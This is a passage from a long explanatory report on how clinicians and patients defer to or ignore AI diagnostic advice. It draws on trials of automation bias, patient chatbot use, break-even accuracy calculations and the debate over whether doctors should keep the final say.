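Keeping AI away from beginners would also keep it from the doctors who may benefit most. In Madrid, the quarter of doctors who did worst without the assistant gained the most from it, about 35 percentage points in top-three accuracy, while the best quarter gained nothing measurable. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this as a lead for further research, partly because doctors who did badly on the unaided cases by chance would tend to do better on the others even if the AI didn't help. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI that looks for collapsed lungs, cites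 earlier work in which the most junior readers also improved the most with AI, but notes that inexperienced readers are the most easily misled.

It is not yet known whether teaching doctors about AI makes them less likely to follow its wrong advice. In the Pakistan trial, wrong advice still misled doctors who had received 20 hours of instruction. But as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Measuring the effect of training would take a trial that randomly assigns doctors to take the course or not. A later trial from the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, instead gave trained doctors a prompt to check the advice.

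### Following advice they doubted

The breast-imaging residents' results suggest that people sometimes follow wrong advice without believing it. The residents gave each case a BI-RADS score and separately recommended a next step, which could be a biopsy, more imaging, a short-term follow-up or routine annual screening. When they scored a case correctly despite a misleading AI estimate, they still followed the AI on the next step 19.4% of the time. They gave a wrong score but recommended the right next step in only 4.3% of evaluations.

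So the residents could understand what a report described and still act on the AI's number. If a radiologist describes a suspicious lump accurately but recommends routine screening in a year, the patient is still diagnosed late. When the AI estimate was misleading, the rate at which junior residents chose the right plan for malignant cases fell from 92% to 48%.

The juniors' BI-RADS scores also got worse with misleading estimates, falling from 57.3% correct to 38.7%. But they struggled with the task even when the estimates were sound, scoring only 44% of the malignant cases correctly.

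The residents' median confidence in the AI was 2 out of 5 for misleading estimates and 4 for sound ones. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study made up mostly of nurses, found the same mismatch between trust and behavior. Participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. Clinicians may accept advice they doubt because they need a better answer to reject it and don't have one.

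The pilot study contrasts its result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images with AI advice but mostly relied on their own judgement. Dermatologists routinely judge skin lesions and probably have their own opinion about an image, whereas the nurses in the pilot study were assessing short written cases that they could not easily check.

### Is it automation, or just bad information?

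Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the trial in Pakistan on the grounds that wrong information misleads doctors whoever supplies it. If a senior colleague had given the participants the same flawed recommendations, their scores might have dropped just as far. In that case the trial would have measured the effect of bad information, and its title would be wrong to attribute the drop to automation.

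The trial cannot show whether it matters that advice comes from a machine, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. One group's advice was good and the other's was bad, so any difference between the groups must come from the quality of the advice. The hidden list in Madrid cannot show this either, because it tests only whether seeing a suggestion matters.

An earlier experiment did vary the stated source of the advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays, each with advice. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI for some participants and from an experienced radiologist for others. For each participant, the advice was accurate on six X-rays and inaccurate on two.

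Inaccurate advice made both groups of doctors much less accurate, and labelling it as coming from an AI made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it to the same extent. This is the best evidence for the objection, and it is consistent with how the residents and nurses accepted recommendations they distrusted. Gaube and colleagues suggest that seeing any diagnosis first may anchor a doctor to it and direct attention to the features that support it.

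Individual doctors differed widely. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received inaccurate advice, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others rejected the inaccurate advice both times. Since each doctor received only two inaccurate pieces of advice, chance would put some at either extreme. Still, an average of about half can include some doctors who check everything and others who check very little. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be susceptible.

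In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials, all the advice was correct, and doctors were more accurate when it was labeled as coming from an AI. If the label makes doctors more willing to accept correct advice, it might also make them more willing to accept wrong advice, but the follow-up could not test that.

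To settle the question for LLMs, a new trial would need to add two groups to the Pakistani design. One would receive the same recommendations, including the planted errors, but labeled as written by an experienced doctor. The other would diagnose the cases without recommendations. Comparing the flawed advice with no advice would show how much harm the advice does. Comparing the two labels would show how much of that harm depends on participants believing that the advice comes from an authoritative machine, and only this part would be specific to automation.

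*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports an experiment outside medicine in which 370 university students assessed job applicants' CVs, either without advice or with advice that supposedly came from a person or an AI. Students scored about 68% without advice, about 73% with correct advice and about 58% with incorrect advice, so incorrect advice lowered scores more than correct advice raised them. Average performance did not differ significantly between advice from a person, advice from an AI and no advice.

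A medical version would have to be much larger than the original. The Pakistani researchers planned for 25 doctors in each group, enough to detect a difference of about eight points between good and bad advice. Any difference between the effects of bad advice from an AI and from a colleague is likely to be smaller.

Knowing whether doctors are more easily persuaded by an AI than by a colleague would help more in choosing a remedy than in judging the danger. If doctors accept bad advice from any source, warning them that a recommendation came from an AI will do little good, and it would be better to have them commit to their own diagnosis before seeing anyone else's. Even if an AI is no more persuasive than a colleague, doctors will hear from it far more often. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors normally ask a colleague about a few difficult patients, after looking at the case themselves.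 Software can offer an opinion on every patient before the doctor has formed one.

### From the experiment to the clinic

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong and set the rate high, at 14% of the eardrum photographs, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the vignettes in the flawed-advice group. They needed frequent errors because an experiment with one error in a thousand cases would require an enormous number of readings. But the number of patients harmed depends on how often the AI errs as well as on how often clinicians follow its errors. If doctors accept half of all wrong suggestions, an AI that is wrong about one patient in 100 will mislead them about at most one in 200, and some of those patients would have been misdiagnosed anyway.

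*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports on clinicians who used a real AI for ear endoscopy. They made 1,300 assessments and initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of them. They switched to its diagnosis in 79% of those cases. Switching corrected many mistakes, with 384 initial errors becoming correct diagnoses. Another 46 diagnoses went from right to wrong, but in 33 of these the clinician had first agreed with the AI and then changed to a different diagnosis. Only 13 correct diagnoses, 1% of all assessments, became wrong after the clinician initially disagreed with the AI.

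Other systems do worse outside the laboratory. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 94 radiographers and students with software that had performed well on its original test images but was right about only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. The software's feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the software was wrong. A hospital that buys a system based on its published accuracy may not know whether it will be as accurate on the hospital's own patients.

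Rare errors could also be harder to catch. People soon learn to look for mistakes when every third case contains one, but a highly reliable system encourages complacency. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the wrong recommendations from an aid that rarely erred. Experiments with high error rates may therefore overstate how many patients are misled and understate how readily a doctor accepts any one mistake.

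None of these clinicians was treating a real patient. The Swedish participants had 30 seconds for each photograph and a single line about a toddler with earache. The Madrid doctors could talk to their simulated patients and request a basic examination, but could not order blood tests or scans. A doctor in a real clinic has more ways to discover that a suggestion is wrong and is accountable for the outcome, but may also be tired, interrupted and behind schedule.

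The most important limitation for understanding delayed diagnosis is that every case ended once the clinician gave an answer. The experiments measured how often clinicians accept a wrong diagnosis when they first see it. In practice, a family doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion may order a test that reveals the error two days later, or may see the patient again after two weeks with a symptom that does not fit. To measure delay, researchers would need to bring the same simulated patient back in worse condition and record how many visits it takes before the doctor abandons the AI's diagnosis.

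## Do patients defer to AI more than clinicians do?

Wrong AI advice misleads people without medical training, but it is harder to tell whether it misleads them more than it misleads clinicians. In one study that included both, lay people became less accurate when the AI was wrong and family doctors did not, but the two groups had different tasks. In another large experiment, lay people often left out of their answers a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned, which is almost the opposite problem.

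Patients and clinicians differ more clearly in the consequences of deferring to AI than in how much they defer. When a hospital doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, colleagues or test results may reveal the mistake, but a patient at home may have neither.

### Who asks a chatbot, and who then sees a doctor

About a third of American adults ask chatbots about their health. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults for its *Poll* (2026) and found that 32% had done so in the past year. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found 34% in a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults that June. A quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

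In the KFF survey, 65% of users gave speed as a major reason for using AI, 19% said they could not afford to see a professional, and 18% said they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, the last two figures were 29% and 38%. TechTarget reports that cost was a minor reason for another 27% of users, so it played some part for nearly half.

Cost looks more important in the Pew figures, where 22% of all adults, or about two thirds of health users, said they wanted information at little or no cost. But people who can afford a doctor may also want free information. The nonprofit West Health asked separately about being unwilling and being unable to pay for a visit, and found that 27% of recent users did not want to pay and 14% could not. Another 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past.

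KFF found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health, and 58% of those who asked about their mental health, did not follow up with a doctor or other health professional. Those who did not follow up about their physical health make up about 12% of American adults.

That 12% doesn't measure delayed diagnoses, or even skipped appointments. Someone who asks about a runny nose doesn't need a doctor, and some of the others would have stayed home even without a chatbot. To find out how many visits chatbots replace, researchers would have to ask people what they were planning to do before they asked the chatbot, and also count those who saw a doctor because of its answer.

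Users' own opinions are also weak evidence, because a person with an undiagnosed cancer might well rate a reassuring answer highly. In the Pew survey, 47% of health users called the information extremely or very helpful and 5% called it unhelpful.

### Good chatbots, poor answers

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how ordinary people use a chatbot to assess symptoms. They asked 1,298 adults in Britain to respond to medical scenarios as if they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. For each of the ten scenarios, three doctors had agreed on the right course of action and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

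The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these people did, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, which is the kind of error that delays diagnosis.

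Much of the models' knowledge did not appear in the chats. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 transcripts. In 16, the person gave only part of the necessary information at first, and mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

Roughly half of the participants whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, or possibly more, did not list one in their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

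The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the person supplied more detail.

Gezzer Ortega, a surgeon interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, describes the problem as a gap in communication more than in knowledge. The distinction matters when applying the results to current models, which are far stronger than those Bean and colleagues tested in the autumn of 2024. More medical knowledge could not have helped the tested models much with naming conditions, because they already did so 95% of the time when given all the facts. A newer chatbot would do better with real users if it asked for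 missing symptoms and made its most important suggestion hard to overlook. Some may now do this, but higher scores on medical exams would not show it.

Tests with simulated patients would not have predicted the human participants' results either. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing the patient, the LLMs named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The human participants also differed from real patients, since they were healthy and working from a written description. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to read a long reply carefully.

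### Lay people and doctors in the skin study

Bean and colleagues did not control when the chatbots were wrong, so their results do not show how often bad advice changes a person's mind. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a study of both lay people and doctors that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

The 623 lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged each photograph once with the AI's help and once without. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar images, or a written explanation from an LLM.

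The AI's help raised participants' average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Most of this gain came from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points. Half of the photographs showed melanoma, so these figures imply that participants became only about one percentage point better at recognising melanoma.

The table shows how much lay people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

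| What participants saw with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM's written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. After statistical adjustment, wrong answers with LLM explanations lowered people's scores by 4.8 points more than wrong answers alone, though the confidence interval (0.3 to 9.3) barely excludes zero.

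In the bottom row, bad advice changed accuracy more than good advice did, but this may not mean that people follow bad advice more readily. People who are right 70% of the time without help can lose 70 percentage points and gain only 30. If they started at about that level on both kinds of photograph, good advice with an LLM explanation corrected over 40% of their errors, and bad advice turned about 30% of their correct answers into wrong ones.

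The LLM explained the AI's answer whether or not the answer was correct. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the LLM cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. The explanations rarely invented features, but they often applied such criteria to features that were faint or only partly present, and lay readers could not easily tell these from clear ones. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

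The 153 primary-care doctors had the much harder job of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, with dozens of skin conditions to choose from. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

Orson Xu, who led the study, attributes the difference to prior knowledge. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, he says doctors can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas people with less experience may take the explanation as a further reason to believe the answer.

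This is plausible, but the doctors' results are weaker support for it than they seem. A doctor who is right about one photograph in nine has very little accuracy to lose, and one who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have deferred completely without any change in score. The doctors also appeared less resistant when they saw the AI's answer and an LLM explanation before making up their own minds, with the share whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential rising by 19 percentage points.

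### Has anyone compared the two groups directly?

Neither study directly compares patients' deference with clinicians'. Bean and colleagues tested no clinicians, and Xu and colleagues warn that their experiments with lay people and with doctors are not directly comparable.

The researchers did give the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who were about seven percentage points more likely than the doctors to be deferential (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). That supports the idea that expertise protects against deference. But the researchers counted anyone who answered correctly only when the AI was right as deferential, including people who would have been wrong anyway. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still misdiagnose two photographs in a row 78% of the time. The students may therefore have seemed more deferential partly because they knew less about skin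 disease.

Comparing separate experiments does not settle the question either. In the Swedish study of ear infections, wrong advice reduced the accuracy of doctors and medical students by about 40% on the misleading photographs, compared with about 30% for lay people given LLM explanations. This does not show that lay people are harder to fool, because the Swedish participants chose among several diagnoses of a child's eardrum, while the lay people had two options.

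A fair comparison would need a decision that both patients and clinicians make in practice, such as whether a symptom needs an examination today, within a week or not at all. Patients and family doctors would assess the same cases, first alone and then with the same AI advice, some of it wrong. The researchers would count how often people abandoned a correct answer and how often they switched from a different wrong answer to the AI's wrong answer.

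### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

Many participants in Bean's experiment failed to use good advice, while those in the skin study accepted bad advice. Either mistake can delay a diagnosis. Marly Garnreiter did not take ChatGPT's suggestion of blood cancer seriously, and Scott Winters, by his lawyers' account, accepted bad advice.

Differences in experimental design probably explain much of the contrast. The skin AI gave one answer to a question with two possible answers, so following it took no effort. The chatbots in Bean's study gave several suggestions over a conversation, and people had to decide which mattered. Some of the wrong conditions people listed may have come from the chatbot, so a person could have ignored good advice and accepted bad advice in the same conversation.

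Bean and colleagues' participants also differed in how they judged the chatbot's answers. One justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a symptom and later used it to check the chatbot's suggestions, much as a careful doctor tests a provisional diagnosis.

A general warning to trust chatbots less might have protected some people in the skin study, but it would have worsened the most common failure in Bean's study. Participants in both studies had no way to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

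### What a patient at home lacks

A doctor can think of a dozen causes for a patient's constant tiredness, but a patient often has one in mind and asks about that. Several people in Bean's experiment typed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the chatbot's likely replies. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), the physician Naheed Ali gives the example of someone who asks which supplements help with tiredness. The reply will probably list iron and vitamins, and may never mention thyroid disease or sleep apnoea. Even if everything on the list were accurate, the person would still not know that there were other conditions to rule out.

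The patient also doesn't get a physical examination. A doctor can measure both legs to check for swelling. If a chatbot asks whether a calf is swollen, the answer depends on whether the patient looks and how much swelling they think is worth mentioning.

Test results are a partial exception, because patients increasingly have copies. KFF found that 41% of people who use AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Test results can improve a chatbot's answer, but they come from tests already ordered, usually to investigate an earlier suspicion. For example, a normal blood count from March is of little use in diagnosing a pain that began in May.

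Finally, someone else may notice a clinician's mistake. A nurse sees that the patient looks worse, or a radiologist reads the scan again. Robert Shpiner, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026) that in emergency departments, a nurse reviews the previous day's discharges and follows up to make sure that nobody missed anything. He would like medical practices to offer patients their own chatbot and have staff review the conversations within a day or so. Someone who had reported bleeding from the ear overnight would then get a call. Shpiner offers no trial of this proposal, and it would not help people who use a chatbot because they have no regular doctor.

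Patients have the advantage of being the first to know when a symptom changes, because they live with it all day, whereas a doctor may see them for 15 minutes. This helps only if they know which changes matter.

### What a reassuring result is worth

Patients who use phone apps to screen photographs for skin cancer may be relying on results they cannot verify. Researchers at Northwestern Medicine tested ten of these apps in a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The apps' sensitivity, the share of cancers they correctly flagged, ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%. None met benchmarks for accurately identifying worrying lesions, Tanatarova reports.

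Suppose that 1,000 people photograph a mole that worries them, and 50 of the moles are cancerous. The least sensitive app would miss 29 of the 50 cancers, and the most sensitive would miss about two. Suppose also that both apps correctly clear 80% of the harmless moles. Someone the weaker app cleared would still have a 3.7% chance of cancer, not much lower than the 5% they started with. With the stronger app, the chance would be about 0.2%.

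The two people might read much the same message on their phones, and neither can tell whether they are the one with good reason to feel relieved or the one who has learned almost nothing. A dermatologist who doubted the result could examine the mole under magnification or remove it for laboratory testing.

When such an app raises a false alarm, the frightened person will usually show the mole to a doctor, who can correct the mistake. But someone who is falsely reassured has no reason to make an appointment, so the mistake may last until the mole changes enough to worry them again.

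## Can deferring to the AI be the safer choice?

A doctor who has the facts of a case in writing and can consult a recent LLM will now often do better by accepting its diagnosis than by overruling it. The evidence for this comes from studies in which the AI made its own mistakes and researchers compared its score with the doctors'. Experiments in which researchers plant errors in the AI's advice cannot show this, because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong.

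### Models that outscore doctors

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two senior physicians, using the written records of 76 real emergency patients in Boston. Each produced a differential diagnosis at three points, based on what was known on arrival, after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the model.

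When patients arrived, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of them, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. It led the better physician by nine patients, but by admission that lead had shrunk to two (81.6% against 78.9%). OpenAI has long since replaced o1, so current models may well do better. But the task was narrow, because the physicians were writing second opinions and not managing patients, as the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

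Newer models also did well on 150 primary-care cases in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026). Doctors' leading diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 57.0% of cases, compared with 66.7% to 78.7% for four general-purpose models and 82.0% for Doctorina, a specialised system. When the alternatives on the reference list also counted as correct, the doctors scored 85.0%, higher than two of the four general-purpose models. Reviewers marked those models separately from the doctors, so small differences between their scores mean little.

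Doctors who use a model that outperforms them may still do worse than the model alone. The first trial to suggest this was by Goh and colleagues (2024), who gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, because later trials found that doctors gain more from AI help. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists two of them. Goh and colleagues (2025) tested patient-management decisions, and McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested whether the top ten diagnoses for difficult published cases included the right one. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2024 vignettes with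 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with the doctor's.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

In the last row, doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they wrote their own first. Neither the difference between these scores nor the AI's lead over them was statistically significant. Even so, doctors using the AI did not outscore the AI alone in any of the four trials.

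### The argument that doctors drag the AI down

In an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. Having doctors correct the AI's errors is then, they write, "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

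Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives two reasons why doctors might make AI's results worse. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It is roughly the reverse of automation bias and is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, in which doctors who rely on AI lose the ability to do the task themselves. The essay predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of its authors stand to gain if that happens, since Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

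Much of the argument depends on a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that human–AI combinations did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.23 standard deviations). But people with AI outperformed people without it in 85% of the studies, by a larger margin (0.64). A hospital deciding between assisted and unassisted doctors should therefore choose the assisted ones. The essay's conclusion applies only if the hospital is also willing to let the AI work unsupervised.

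### What ignoring good advice costs

In a study of skin disease, the same doctors made both kinds of mistake. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer from CORA, an LLM system that looks up medical texts and cites them. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

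On 171 occasions, the doctor's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right. The doctors failed to adopt the correct answer on 61 of these. On another 48 occasions, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, and the doctors gave up the correct answer on 17. Ignoring good advice therefore accounted for more than three times as many errors as following bad advice.

In the paper, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and the assisted doctors were right in 608. If the doctors had accepted every one of CORA's answers, they would have lost 31 correct answers that they kept when CORA was wrong, but would still have been right in 36 more decisions overall.

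Marly Garnreiter set aside a correct suggestion from ChatGPT. When a doctor does the same, the missed chance can be hard to notice, because the record may show only that the doctor considered the suggestion and decided against it.

### The break-even accuracy

How accurate must an AI be before its advice does more good than harm? Suppose that doctors who see its advice are right with probability *c* when the AI is right and *w* when it is wrong, and that they are right with probability *u* unaided. If the AI has accuracy *p*, the doctors' accuracy with it is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*. The AI helps when

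*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* > *u*.

Gathering the terms in *p* gives *p*(*c* − *w*) > *u* − *w*. Doctors do better with right advice than with wrong advice, so *c* − *w* is positive, and dividing by it gives

*p* > (*u* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

In an invented example, doctors are right 75% of the time without the AI (*u*), 90% of the time when the AI is right (*c*) and 45% of the time when it is wrong (*w*). The AI then improves their accuracy only if it is right more than about 67% of the time (0.30/0.45). An AI that is right 80% of the time would raise their accuracy to 81%, despite the errors they adopt from it. In the Madrid trial, too, the AI helped overall even though doctors adopted some of its errors. An AI that is right only 60% of the time would lower their accuracy to 72%.

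Complete deference requires a more accurate AI than selective use does. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer is right with probability *p*. When *p* > *w* / (1 − *c* + *w*), that is more accurate than a doctor's selective use of the advice. With the same invented numbers, the threshold is about 0.82. Doctors should therefore consult the AI but keep questioning its advice when *p* is between 0.67 and 0.82. Above 0.82, they would do better, on average, to accept every answer.

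In the skin study, the counts give *c* ≈ 0.90, *w* ≈ 0.34 and *u* ≈ 0.71. The two thresholds are therefore about 0.66 and 0.76, and CORA's accuracy of 0.875 was above both.

These thresholds are approximate, partly because the questions the AI gets wrong also tend to be harder for doctors. Unaided, doctors were right on 73% of the questions that CORA got right and 52% of those it got wrong. If CORA's additional errors fell on equally hard questions, the doctors' unaided score would be lower too, and CORA's advice would do harm only if its accuracy fell below about 53%.

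The value of *p* is more uncertain. The questions came from public exam collections, and Chanda and colleagues used only those for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. On open-ended questions drawn from newer case reports, CORA was right 62% of the time with a Llama 4 model like the one the doctors used. Nobody tested doctors on those newer questions, so *c*, *w* and *u* are unknown for that set. The formula is unreliable if a hospital takes the AI's accuracy from one set of cases and the doctors' behaviour from another.

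### Harm that an average conceals

An AI can be well above the break-even point and still make care worse for the patients with the most to lose. In a group of 1,000 patients, 980 might have a common illness and 20 a rare disease that looks like it. If the AI correctly diagnoses 90% of the common cases and 10% of the rare ones, its overall accuracy is 88.4%.

With the invented values of *c*, *w* and *u* from above, the AI raises the number of correct diagnoses in the common group from 735 to about 838 and lowers it in the rare group from 15 to about 10. The total rises by 98, so the AI would look like a clear success in an evaluation that reported only accuracy. But if missing the rare disease does more than about 20 times as much harm as misdiagnosing the common one, patients as a whole are worse off. That ratio is easy to reach when the common illness gets better by itself and the rare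 one can kill.

The example overstates the harm of deferring to the AI, since doctors also do worse with rare diseases and would have fewer correct answers to lose. It is hard to say by how much, because studies seldom report which patients the errors affect. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told Science Media Centre that the Boston study did not analyze where o1 failed, so its mistakes might be concentrated among patients who are elderly, do not speak English or have atypical symptoms.

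In another experiment, Brodeur and colleagues used teaching cases to count how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in the first list of possible diagnoses. An early version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than the doctors did, although it wrote up its reasoning far better. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that in a few recent studies, doctors matched or beat AI on cases with atypical features.

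### Do doctors and the AI make the same mistakes?

Whether a doctor should defer to the AI depends on more than which of them is usually right. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who objected to the Pakistani trial's title, propose a framework with two dimensions. Relative accuracy is how often the AI is right compared with the clinician, and complementarity is how far the two make different errors. These dimensions define four zones, and the arithmetic above suggests what a doctor should do in each.

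| | Different errors | Mostly the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| **AI more accurate** | Follow the AI by default, and investigate disagreements | Defer, since the doctor's review catches little |
| **Doctor more accurate** | The doctor decides, with the AI as a second opinion | Leave the AI out, since its advice adds little but risk |

In the skin study, CORA was more accurate than the physicians, but their own first answer was right in 48 of the 92 cases CORA got wrong. A physician who always knew which answer to believe would have scored 94%, compared with 87.5% for one who always deferred to CORA. The physicians scored 82.6% because they could see each disagreement but often could not tell who was right.

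Combining doctors' and models' answers mechanically avoids some of that difficulty. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that on more than 2,000 written cases, mixed groups of physicians and LLMs outperformed groups of only physicians or only LLMs. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to physicians and LLMs making systematically different errors. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes research in which models ranked the correct diagnosis first more often after receiving a pooled list from resident physicians. Both findings are evidence against the claim that human input necessarily makes a strong AI less accurate, though a busy clinic rarely has several doctors whose opinions can be pooled.

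The same AI may belong in different zones for different tasks. It might assess a written history better than the clinician but be no help in judging whether an abdomen feels rigid.

### Who should have the last word

In a survey by the physician network Sermo, 99% of doctors wanted the final say over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The survey only measures what doctors want, and they have as clear a stake in who gets the final say as the essay's investors do.

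In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that performing a diagnostic task amounts to practising medicine and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. This does not answer the essay by Emanuel and his co-authors, who limit their claim to cognitive tasks and accept that surgery and other procedures need people.

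Adam Rodman, who co-wrote both the Boston study and the four-zone framework, gives a better reason for the doctor to keep authority. He told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that LLMs are very good at integrating information a physician has already selected but poor at the rest of the diagnostic process, such as examining the patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or telephoning other people. On this view, the doctor may know something that never reached the model.

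Better diagnoses also don't always make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics in which an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The evidence on insulin dosing is more favourable to AI. In a 2023 randomised trial described by Medical Economics, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. But the patients in that trial had already been diagnosed, and most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases.

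Still, the doctor's signature is not a safeguard in itself. AHRQ warns that human oversight assumes effective and consistent reviewers, which clinicians are not always. A doctor could keep final authority but accept the AI's reading of a written case by default, overruling it mainly when an examination or conversation has revealed something new. This would capture much of the benefit in the skin study while letting the doctor act on what only the doctor has seen.

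### When the symptoms continue

Nearly all the evidence for deferring to the AI concerns a first diagnosis, made from a case that someone else has written up. A patient who comes back still ill is a different problem, because someone must decide what to ask or test next and whether the first diagnosis still holds.

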